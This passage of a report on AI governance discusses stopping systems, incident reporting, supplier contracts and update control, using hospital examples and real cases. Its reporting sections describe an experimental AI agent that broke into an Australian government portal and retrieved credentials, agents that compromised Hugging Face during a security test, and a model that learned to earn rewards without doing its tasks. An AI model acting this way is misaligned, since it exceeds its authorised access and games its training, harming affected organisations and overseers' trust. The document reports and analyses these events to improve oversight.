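The European Union's AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that the person overseeing it can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26(2) requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also monitor the system. If there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market.

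These duties are not yet in force. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 26(2) unusually requires the overseer to have authority, but a hospital could comply on paper by naming a nurse whose objections colleagues ignore. Article 26(5) leaves the deployer to judge when a risk justifies suspension. If the head of inpatient services makes that judgment, she may apply her own threshold of 8 per cent. *The Law of Stop* adds that the deployer monitors the system against instructions written by the provider, and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find risks that arise when staff follow those instructions.

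When a public authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority must act itself. But no authority can operate the stop button, and nobody has to confirm that a suspended system has stopped running. A hospital that suspends its alert cannot make other hospitals suspend the same product, even if it has the same fault there.

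The Act does not define a safe state or specify who may authorise a return to service. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping a system, and none fully set out when it could resume.

### The staged return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a more developed procedure. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, followed by European and other regulators on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA acted before anyone had established the cause. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, because cutting a flight short can also be dangerous.

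The FAA did not lift the order until 18 November 2020, 20 months later. The problem involved MCAS and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a part would not have solved it. An FAA directive set out the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The FAA made the return depend on proof that the specific risk had gone, not on a date set in advance or the end of the accident investigation.

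The table applies the same stages to the deterioration alert.

| Stage | Boeing 737 MAX | Deterioration alert |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Regulators ground the fleet, but aircraft in the air may land | A named clinician switches the alert off on each ward once nurses have begun their own checks |
| Diagnosis | Investigators examine the software, sensor, pilots and certification | The safety officer and supplier work out which patients the alert misses, and why |
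| Repair | Boeing changes the software, and pilots receive new training | The supplier retrains the model, or the hospital changes the threshold or staffing |
| Validation | The regulator reviews and recertifies the aircraft | The hospital tests the alert on current patients without showing staff the results |
| Return | Each aircraft flies only after it has received every correction | Each ward resumes only after its staff have had training and the test has covered patients like theirs |

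A suspension should last until the system meets its conditions, rather than end on a fixed date as an approval should. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so some of the costs may have outlasted the halt. A hospital that suspends its alert "for three months" would have a similar problem, because a date does not specify what has to change.

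The test for returning to service also has to be stricter than the test that raised the warning. In the monitoring example, the hospital raised a warning when the alert missed 15 or more of 50 deteriorating patients. If the same threshold were used for the return to service, an alert that still detected only 65 per cent of cases after a failed repair would pass about 19 per cent of the time. If the hospital allowed at most 11 misses, only about 3 per cent of failed repairs would pass, but an alert fully restored to 80 per cent would fail about 29 per cent of the time and need another test. At 40 cases a month, each test would take about five weeks and add roughly $500,000 to the cost of the fallback.

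That cost puts pressure on whoever authorises the return. The head of inpatient services would gain from resuming as soon as the risk fell below 8 per cent, even though the right threshold for everyone is 0.8 per cent. Many people should therefore be able to stop the alert, but only someone who does not pay for the fallback should be able to restart it. The FAA held this power over the 737 MAX, while the airlines and Boeing bore much of the cost of waiting. The hospital could give it to the safety officer. Because she would tend to wait too long, she should have to apply conditions written before the test and explain any delay once the alert has met them.

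### Pauses at AI companies

AI companies have no regulator equivalent to the FAA when they suspend work on their own models. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It continued developing Astra, but paused internal activities involving the model that did not meet strengthened security controls and moved it to isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools.

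This was a partial suspension, and OpenAI decided when it began and what controls an activity had to meet to continue. Such a condition is more useful than a date, and restricting the dangerous activities may have been better than stopping everything. But the company had a commercial interest in continuing, and no outside body had to agree that the controls were sufficient.

Outsiders may not even know that a pause has taken place. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that in February it had undone part of the training of a model called Mythos Preview, after finding that the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks as intended. In April it had frozen some of its training environments. It had announced neither measure at the time. These cases show that companies do sometimes interrupt their own work, but secrecy makes it impossible to count the occasions when they considered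 a pause and decided against it. (The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was different, because a government order prompted it.)

### Why a stop needs a tested fallback

The water crews rarely stopped an urgent job if no replacement crew was available. They consulted the dispatchers and carried on, sometimes after adjusting the plan to reduce the danger. They were free to stop at any time, but stopping would have left people without water or a street flooding.

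A hospital without a fallback is in the same position. If its nurses could no longer do manual checks, switching off the alert would force it to close beds and send patients elsewhere. If that cost $4 million a month instead of $400,000, the threshold for suspension would rise from 0.8 to 8 per cent, even for a director who counted all the harm. For a manager who bore a tenth of the harm, it would rise to 80 per cent. At a risk of 3 per cent, both would keep the alert running. The director would be right to do so given her remaining options, but the hospital would have made a mistake earlier by letting its manual checks lapse.

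Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, make the same argument about banks. They write that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers will not disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it. To keep that work going, they suggest options including manual processing, simple fallback rules, a reduced service and a different system. They also cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals in which about 72 per cent named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. Duffus and May both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks and ran the survey. The survey measured how prepared people felt, so it does not show how often they fail to stop a system.

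The fallback can provide less than the normal service. *The Law of Stop* proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum during an AI interruption. For a hospital, this might mean being able to decide which patients need care first. According to Perez, existing rules on emergency planning and data recovery do not require organisations to be able to deliver the service without AI.

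Keeping a fallback ready can cost little compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose training and drills cost $20,000 a month, and the alert develops a fault that raises the risk of serious harm to 3 per cent a month for three months. A hospital with a working fallback would suspend the alert, avoiding $1.5 million of expected harm a month at a monthly cost of $400,000. Its net saving over three months would be $3.3 million, enough to pay for 165 months of preparation, so the fallback would be worth its cost if such a fault occurred at least once every 14 years or so. It would be harder to justify for a minor system whose failures staff would notice immediately.

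An untested fallback plan may also rest on false assumptions, such as that a ward has two spare nurses at night or that everyone remembers how to score a patient's vital signs by hand. Each ward could test the plan by working one shift every three months without the alert. The alert would still run in the background, and a senior nurse would watch its output and intervene if a patient was in danger. The hospital would record how long the change took, how many of the planned checks the nurses completed, and which deteriorating patients they missed. The clinician with the right to suspend the alert could use these results to estimate both *C* and *q*. If the nurses completed only 60 per cent of their checks, she would know that she needed more staff before she could safely switch off the alert.

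## Reporting incidents inside and outside the organisation

The clinician with authority to suspend the deterioration alert can act only on failures she hears about. When a patient collapses and the alert did not go off, staff have to decide whether the event counts as an incident, whether the AI contributed to it, whom to tell inside the hospital, and whom to tell outside it. Different people often make these decisions, and any one of the decisions can stop the report from going further.

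### How a report gets lost

Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a failure that cut users off in several countries. Under the monitor's framework, the outage itself caused no harm because it led to no injuries or other listed harms. That test is reasonable for a chatbot, but a hospital that applied it when its alert went down for a night would record no incident as long as every patient happened to survive.

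The owners of a prediction system also accept some failures in advance. In a month with 40 deteriorating patients, an alert that detects 80 per cent of them will miss about 8. If detection falls to 65 per cent, it will miss about 14, and nothing distinguishes the 6 additional misses from the 8 the hospital expected. A manager who judges each case separately can reasonably conclude each time that the alert was performing normally. It is therefore safer for nurses to record every missed patient and for someone who sees the total to judge the alert's performance.

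Deciding whether the AI contributed is harder, because several things tend to go wrong at once. Suppose a patient deteriorates on a short-staffed night, the laboratory returns a blood test late, and the AI alert does not fire. The manager recording the cause can see the staff rota but not the alert's log, so she will probably write "staffing".

Staff may hesitate to report incidents even inside the organisation. At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the barriers to raising safety concerns. A nurse who does speak up may tell the IT department, which will close the case if the software was running. Reports to outsiders often go through lawyers and executives, who know that a report can lead to an investigation or a claim.

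The table follows 100 missed patients through the four decisions, using invented proportions.

| Decision | Who might make it | Why the report might stop | Share that continues | Reports left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an incident? | The nurse | The miss looks like a one-off | 60% | 60 |
| Did the AI contribute? | The line manager | Another cause is easier to see | 30% | 18 |
| Who inside should know? | The line manager | The report reaches someone who cannot act on it | 80% | about 14 |
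| Who outside should know? | Lawyers and executives | They fear liability or bad publicity | 50% | about 7 |

If a law made the hospital report every case that got through the first three decisions, outsiders would hear of 14 patients instead of 7. If the software attached its log to every incident form, so that nobody had to guess the AI's role, they would hear of 24 (60 × 0.8 × 0.5) even without the law. Nobody knows the true proportions, and they will vary between hospitals, but a legal duty to report can only affect cases that staff have already recognised.

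### The Mayo Clinic lawsuit

Reporting inside an organisation also depends on how it treats people who report. In July 2026 Traci Tamiko Eto, a former research director who led AI compliance at Mayo Clinic, sued the American hospital group in federal court. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Former Mayo Clinic research director sues system over alleged retaliation*, she claims Mayo broke laws on whistleblowing, disability and medical leave. Her allegations are unproven, and Mayo disputes them.

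According to her account in MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026), she told her supervisor in early 2024 that Mayo's internal review board had not properly examined how the organisation removed identifying details from patient data. She says the supervisor did not dispute this but objected that a new review would slow research and so damage Mayo's competitive advantage. She also alleges that a colleague approved a high-risk experimental device for heart surgery that the board had not reviewed.

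Her complaint about MAYA, Mayo's digital assistant, is the most relevant to incident reporting. She alleges that its team deleted unfavourable results, and that ten separate whistleblower reports raised similar concerns, including a claim that investigators were trying to disguise a 67 per cent error rate. She says that after she sent a report to the legal department, managers excluded her from executive meetings, called her a "poor cultural fit" and demoted her. While she was on medical leave, Mayo told her that it was eliminating her position. The lawsuit says the reduction affected only her role. Her employment ended on 1 December 2025, according to MedCity News (2026).

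Mayo told MPR News that it "categorically denies" the allegations (*'If you're not first, you're last'*, 2026). In late July it filed a 33-page memorandum disputing her claims, especially that her dismissal was discriminatory. It had earlier said that its research and clinical work comply with the law and that privacy, security and transparency are part of its AI processes.

If Eto's account is accurate, staff recognised the problem and reported it repeatedly, but the reports failed because of how managers responded. More forms or training would not have helped. If Mayo is right, an employer ended a job for legitimate reasons and now faces a damaging accusation. An organisation can reduce both risks by having someone outside the reporting line, such as a board member, review any demotion or dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer could block retaliation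 or, if the decision was justified, record the reasons for it.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it. In its account of the crash, Cruise called its car's initial impact with the woman unavoidable. The dragging was the automated system's error, so regulators particularly needed to know about it.

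Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, a report that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. But staff did not mention the dragging aloud, and Quinn Emanuel thought poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

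On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Self Drive News attributes the suspension to the details Cruise had not disclosed in its first meetings. The department said in its order that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency, but it also treated the cars as an unreasonable risk to the public. It might therefore have suspended the permits even if Cruise had given a full and prompt account.

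Quinn Emanuel's investigators interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. They attributed much of the mishandling to "a failure of leadership within Cruise" (quoted in SFist, 2024). Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators. Quinn Emanuel also concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators.

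Cruise paid for that report, and the official cases went further. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years.

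California's utilities commission, which licenses passenger services, had a separate case against Cruise. A filing by Cruise shows that it offered to settle on 5 January 2024, almost three weeks before it published the Quinn Emanuel report. A judge then ordered Cruise to attach the report to its request for approval of the settlement, so the commission would not have to judge the offer on the company's summary alone.

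People at Cruise knew about the dragging before the meetings, since it was in the video they had brought. The first three decisions had therefore gone as they should, and the failure was in what the company told outsiders. A reporting deadline could not have prevented this, because Cruise contacted regulators within a day. A form with a specific question, such as whether the vehicle moved after the first contact, would have made the dragging much harder to omit. A duty to hand over the complete video and vehicle data would have done the same, and officials could have examined the evidence without relying on a video call.

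### The Medicare portal breach

In 2026 OpenAI had the opposite problem and took too long to contact anyone. It had asked an experimental model with fewer safeguards than its public products to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

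Nobody was injured, and OpenAI says the agent opened no individual patient records. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, reports that the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct how the breach was reported. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of earlier training and evaluation. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it e-mailed an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail arrived.

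The delay therefore had three parts. The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, OpenAI then kept it to itself for at least 29 days, and the Australian government took another nine days to inform its leaders. Services Australia had to go through the same four decisions again, including recognising the message as an incident and working out whom to tell. A named contact who answers at any hour would have shortened the government's nine-day delay. OpenAI could also have reported the breach through more than one channel.

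At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by his account, OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates.

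Four weeks of waiting did not make the first message accurate. The September e-mail said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement said that the agent had retrieved some. Waiting for facts can be sensible, since a wrong warning wastes the recipient's time and may cause alarm, but an early report marked as provisional would have let Services Australia investigate for itself. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed the sites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

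The government announced its own response on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models "go rogue". The recommendation behind this only advises the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations without releasing the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published document creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. OpenAI has said it would welcome such a duty.

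### Reporting rules in Europe and the United States

The scope of a reporting rule depends heavily on which events trigger a report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems. NHTSA's standing general order covers crashes involving automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that require an attentive driver. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective that June.

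| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | NHTSA order, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider, after the deployer has informed it | Manufacturers and operators named in the order |
| Events covered | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Crashes on public roads with specified results, such as a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian |
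| Link to the AI | An established or reasonably likely causal link | The system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash |
| Longest delay | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or critical infrastructure | 5 days from notice of a serious crash; monthly reports for lesser crashes involving automated driving |
| In force | In practice, once the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |

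The American order almost completely removes one of the four decisions, because a company has to judge only whether its software was on, not whether it contributed to the crash. Companies therefore also report crashes that the automation did not cause, such as when a stationary robotaxi is hit from behind, but the regulator can filter those out afterwards. Under Article 73, the provider decides whether a causal link is reasonably likely, even though it has an interest in concluding that it isn't.

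A rule like NHTSA's for the deterioration alert would cover every patient who died or needed intensive care while the alert was in use. In a large hospital, this would produce more reports than a regulator could read. A narrower trigger might work better, such as an unexpected death within 24 hours of a low score from the alert, because staff could still apply it without deciding what caused the death.

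Article 73 of the EU AI Act may apply to few incidents in European hospitals. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries and deaths remain subject to the separate reporting rules for medical devices.

The two deadlines differ less than they seem to, because both run from the moment the company learns of the event. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days to report a serious crash instead of one. Article 73 would not have covered the Medicare breach, since the model was not a high-risk product on the EU market, but if it had, the European limit of 15 days would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's e-mail. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. If a company does not look for incidents, it does not learn of them and its time limit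 does not start. This strengthens the incentive not to look that Owens and colleagues suspected in hospitals.

A duty to report incidents therefore needs to include a duty to look for them. For the alert, the hospital could hold a monthly review of patients who were unexpectedly transferred to intensive care. Contracts can also require suppliers to notify the hospital of faults found elsewhere.

### Confidential reports of near misses

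Mandatory reporting rules mostly apply after harm has occurred, but near misses are more common and can reveal the same faults. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA has funded since 1976. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish anyone. Its analysts read each report, may call the reporter with questions, and remove details that identify people before adding the report to a public database.

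The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. A pilot who misread an instruction therefore has a reason to report the error even if nobody else noticed it, whereas a purely mandatory system would give her a reason to hide it. The protection does not cover accidents or criminal acts.

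A similar scheme for hospital AI could receive a nurse's account of a single silent alert and compare it with accounts from other hospitals. She would not need to show that the alert was faulty or get her manager's approval. The legal basis partly exists, because American hospitals can already share reports with patient safety organisations under a 2005 federal law that keeps the reports confidential. These reports probably lack the necessary technical detail, and a report that omits the software version and the alarm threshold is of little use to anyone investigating a model.

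Confidential reporting also has drawbacks. Once analysts have removed the names, an investigator cannot return to the reporter months later, and a patient's family cannot use the report to hold anyone to account. A confidential scheme could not have replaced the duty that Cruise broke, because the regulator needed to know which company's car had dragged a pedestrian to take that company's cars off the road. Hospitals need both confidential reports and reports that identify those involved, and staff will trust the confidential system only if managers cannot search it for names.

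### Report counts as a manager's target

The number of incident reports can rise because safety got worse or because people reported a larger share of incidents. The number of incidents OpenAI has disclosed depends partly on how hard it has searched. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations, and it said it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing past activity. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic said it was not aware of any similar incidents involving Australian government websites. That might be because its models are safer or because it searched differently, and the two companies' counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

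Crash counts also depend on how much a company learns about its crashes. A driverless taxi sends its operator detailed data after a collision, while the maker of an ordinary car with driver assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. The company with better data will report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe. Public incident databases, such as the one used in *The Law of Stop*, also omit incidents that never became public.

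A hospital can separate the two explanations by checking for missed patients independently of staff reports. Suppose staff report 30 missed patients in a quarter. The safety officer reviews a random sample of charts and finds 20 missed patients, 5 of whom staff had reported. This suggests that staff report about a quarter of all misses, so the true total is about 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120. In the next quarter, staff report 45 misses, and they had reported 10 of the 20 she finds in a new sample. The estimated total is now 45 ÷ 0.5 = 90, a quarter lower than before, even though reports rose by half.

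Such small samples give only rough estimates. The method also assumes that staff are no more likely to report misses that show up clearly in the charts than other misses. If they are, the true total is higher than the estimate. David Bates of Harvard University told the National Academies workshop that relying on spontaneous reports reduces harm less than people would like, and said he hoped automated detection would reveal problems that staff do not report. Automated detection would replace much of the chart reading, provided the detection software is independent of the alert.

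Rewarding the head of inpatient services for fewer reports would encourage the under-reporting that Cristina Banks warned about. A target for more reports is less dangerous, but staff can meet it by filing trivial ones. The hospital could instead judge the head on how quickly her wards respond to reports, and on the share of independently discovered misses that her staff had already reported. In the example, that share rose from 25 to 50 per cent, which she could not have achieved by discouraging reports.

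## Reviewing suppliers and their updates

When the safety officer finds in the charts that the alert missed a patient, the information needed to explain why may be on the supplier's computers. A supplier that hosts the model usually keeps the logs, decides when the model changes and can switch it off. Whatever authority the hospital gives its medical director, she cannot direct the supplier's engineers unless a contract obliges them to act.

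Duffus and May argue that a named owner inside a bank has no real authority over a supplier's system unless the contract grants it, and that older software agreements typically don't. In a hospital, purchasing staff may therefore decide how much authority the medical director has over a product before she hears of it.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a commercial language model. The supplier sets the model's values and limits in training, the organisation writes standing instructions and designs the workflow, and the user asks the questions. Better instructions cannot remove limits that the supplier has trained into the model. Park tested this by giving 20 two-option dilemmas to models, including Meta's Llama before and after such training. After the training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave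 it a legitimate reason to do so.

Park also uses a standard measure of the distance between probabilities to calculate how far a model must be able to move from its default behaviour before it favours the other option. If the model normally picks one option 90 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.51. At 99 per cent it is 1.61, about three times as far. A hospital whose triage assistant is too reassuring may therefore be unable to correct it by rewriting its instructions. Park's dilemmas concerned management decisions, not medical ones, and some of the limits on changing a model's behaviour also prevent dangerous advice. Still, the hospital should find out before buying whether the model will change its answer when clinicians need it to.

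A supplier keeps logs for its own purposes and may delete them before the customer has finished using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a general-purpose language model, so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. The invented hospital's monitoring test takes about five weeks, so if it relied on 30-day logs, it would lose the earliest records before the test ended. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a scheme to store safeguard data in cloud systems that the customer controls. The company presents this as a privacy measure, but it could also leave more of the evidence with the customer.

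### Six rights to put in the contract

| Right | What it lets the hospital do | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Look for a fault that another customer has found | Each hospital discovers the fault through its own patients |
| Notice of model changes | Repeat its local test before the change | The test results describe a model that no longer runs |
| Access to performance data and logs | Measure detection and investigate single failures | The hospital depends on the supplier's averages |
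| Refusal or delay of an update | Keep the tested version while it tests the new one | The supplier alone chooses the date |
| Return to the earlier version | Undo a bad update within hours | The hospital must choose between a bad alert and no alert |
| Suspension without penalty | Stop the alert on safety grounds alone | Stopping costs more, so the hospital waits longer |

Duffus and May recommend versions of the first three, and would also require the supplier to pass on complaints that suggest an AI fault.

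Small hospitals benefit most from being told about incidents elsewhere, because they take longer to detect faults themselves. A hospital with five deteriorating patients a month needs ten months to notice that a system's detection rate has fallen from 80 to 65 per cent, while one with 40 a month needs five weeks. If the large hospital reports the fault and the supplier promptly warns its other customers, the small hospital learns of it almost nine months earlier and avoids missing six or seven deteriorating patients.

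Sometimes only the supplier can trace the cause of an incident. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a security test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The right to return to an earlier version makes it much less expensive to act on a suspected problem. In the suspension example, manual checks cost $400,000 a month and a serious failure costs $50 million, so the hospital should stop the alert when the monthly risk of such a failure exceeds 0.8 per cent. If it can return to the old version for $20,000 of staff time, it should do so once the new version adds 0.04 percentage points to the coming month's risk (20,000 ÷ 50,000,000).

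Payment terms also affect the decision to suspend. If the supplier charges an extra $100,000 for each month of suspension, a hospital that counts all the harm as well as the charge would wait until the risk exceeded 1 per cent. A fixed fee that the hospital owes either way should make no difference, although managers may dislike paying for a system they are not using. If the supplier refunds a monthly fee of $50,000 during a safety suspension, the threshold falls to 0.7 per cent, and the supplier has a reason to repair the fault quickly.

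The contract should also name who receives the notices. A warning sent only to the purchasing department could sit unread for as long as OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia did, so warnings should also go to the safety officer.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers can change which model answers a question without changing the product's name. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and send risky ones to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions in this way. It then retrained the biology classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic expected users to notice the change on everyday health questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results, and healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical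 tasks.

A hospital that tested the product in July with 1,000 clinical questions might have seen the classifier divert 400 of them. After the August update it would divert about 60, so the other 340 would get answers from a different model than they did in the test. The new answers may well be better, but nobody at the hospital has checked them.

Users cannot always see when a supplier has changed or restricted an AI system. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that certain safeguards against using the model to develop competing models would limit its effectiveness without the user seeing it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a hospital was unlikely to encounter it. A hospital can still check its deterioration alert for unannounced changes by running the same 50 old patient records through it every week. If any score differs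 from the week before, something has changed. Language models need a larger comparison, because their answers vary even when the model has not been altered.

An announced improvement to a model can also make its approval out of date. Suppose the hospital approved the alert at a threshold of 40, where it detected 80 per cent of deteriorating patients. The supplier then retrains the model, and the new version is better at separating sick patients from stable ones but gives everyone lower scores. At the same threshold, it detects only 65 per cent of deteriorating patients. The supplier can truthfully report better accuracy, and purchasing or IT staff may treat the update as a routine installation.

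To prevent this, the supplier would announce the update at least 30 days ahead and give the reason for it, the data used and the results at different kinds of hospital. The safety officer would then decide whether the change could affect which patients set off the alert. If it could, as with a change to the model, its inputs or its scoring, the approval would not cover the new version until somebody renewed it. Otherwise, as with a corrected spelling mistake on the screen, the approval would still hold.

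The hospital's analyst would next run the new version on the records of recent patients, for which she needs a test copy. Both versions score the same patients, so she can concentrate on those whose results differ. Of 100 deteriorating patients, both versions might detect 60, neither 15, only the old version 20 and only the new version 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur about once in 500 tests. The hospital has seen 100 such patients in the past two and a half months, so the analyst can have her answer within days. But the old alert influenced how nurses treated those patients, so the hospital has to confirm the result by monitoring after the switch.

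The hospital could still adopt the update if the analyst finds that, at a threshold of 31, the new version detects 82 per cent of patients with fewer false alarms than before. The clinician responsible for the threshold could then choose 31, and whoever signed the original approval could renew it for the new version and threshold on the same wards. If they had not decided by the release date, the hospital would stay on the old version. After switching, it should keep the old version available for at least five weeks, because its monitoring needs that long to detect a serious decline.

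### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain permission for some updates in advance. A manufacturer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews the planned changes along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make them without another application.

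The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new application.

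An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has an example similar to the deterioration alert. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this only if the retrained software's detection performance stays within a fixed margin of the original version's. This prevents a gradual decline that could go unnoticed if each update were compared only with the previous one. FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, and a manufacturer should not release an update that fails its test.

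A plan has legal force once FDA has authorised it. A manufacturer that departs from it generally makes its product "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seize the product or go to court. But the hospital is not a party to the plan. FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users what has changed and how the device now performs. The choices that matter most to a hospital appear only among the 2024 version's example questions for manufacturers. One asks whether users will be able to opt out of an update, and another asks whether there will be a plan to return to an earlier version. These questions do not oblige manufacturers to offer either option.

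An update can also meet its target on average but fail at one hospital. If ten hospitals supply equal numbers of test cases, and detection falls by 20 points at one and stays the same at the others, the average falls by two points, which is within a three-point margin. FDA will consider plans that adapt a model to each site, but a hospital would still need to test the adapted model on its own patients.

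The plans also cover only products that go through FDA's device review. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* warns that regulators such as FDA have not evaluated or authorised general-purpose commercial models for clinical decision support. A hospital that builds an assistant on such a model therefore cannot rely on a change control plan to govern the supplier's updates.

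### Provider and deployer in the EU

The EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system most of the duties over its design. The provider must manage risks, test the system, write instructions for use and monitor its performance after sale. If the system does not comply with the Act, the provider must correct, disable or withdraw it.

Besides oversight and suspension, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the supplier holds all the logs, the hospital can comply without keeping any. The six-month minimum would also be too short for the hospital with five cases a month, which needs ten months to complete one monitoring test.

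Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes that the provider of a continuously learning system planned in the original assessment, much as an FDA plan would. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrains the alert on its own patients might therefore become its provider, unless the original provider had planned for local training. This could discourage hospitals from correcting a model that works poorly for their patients.

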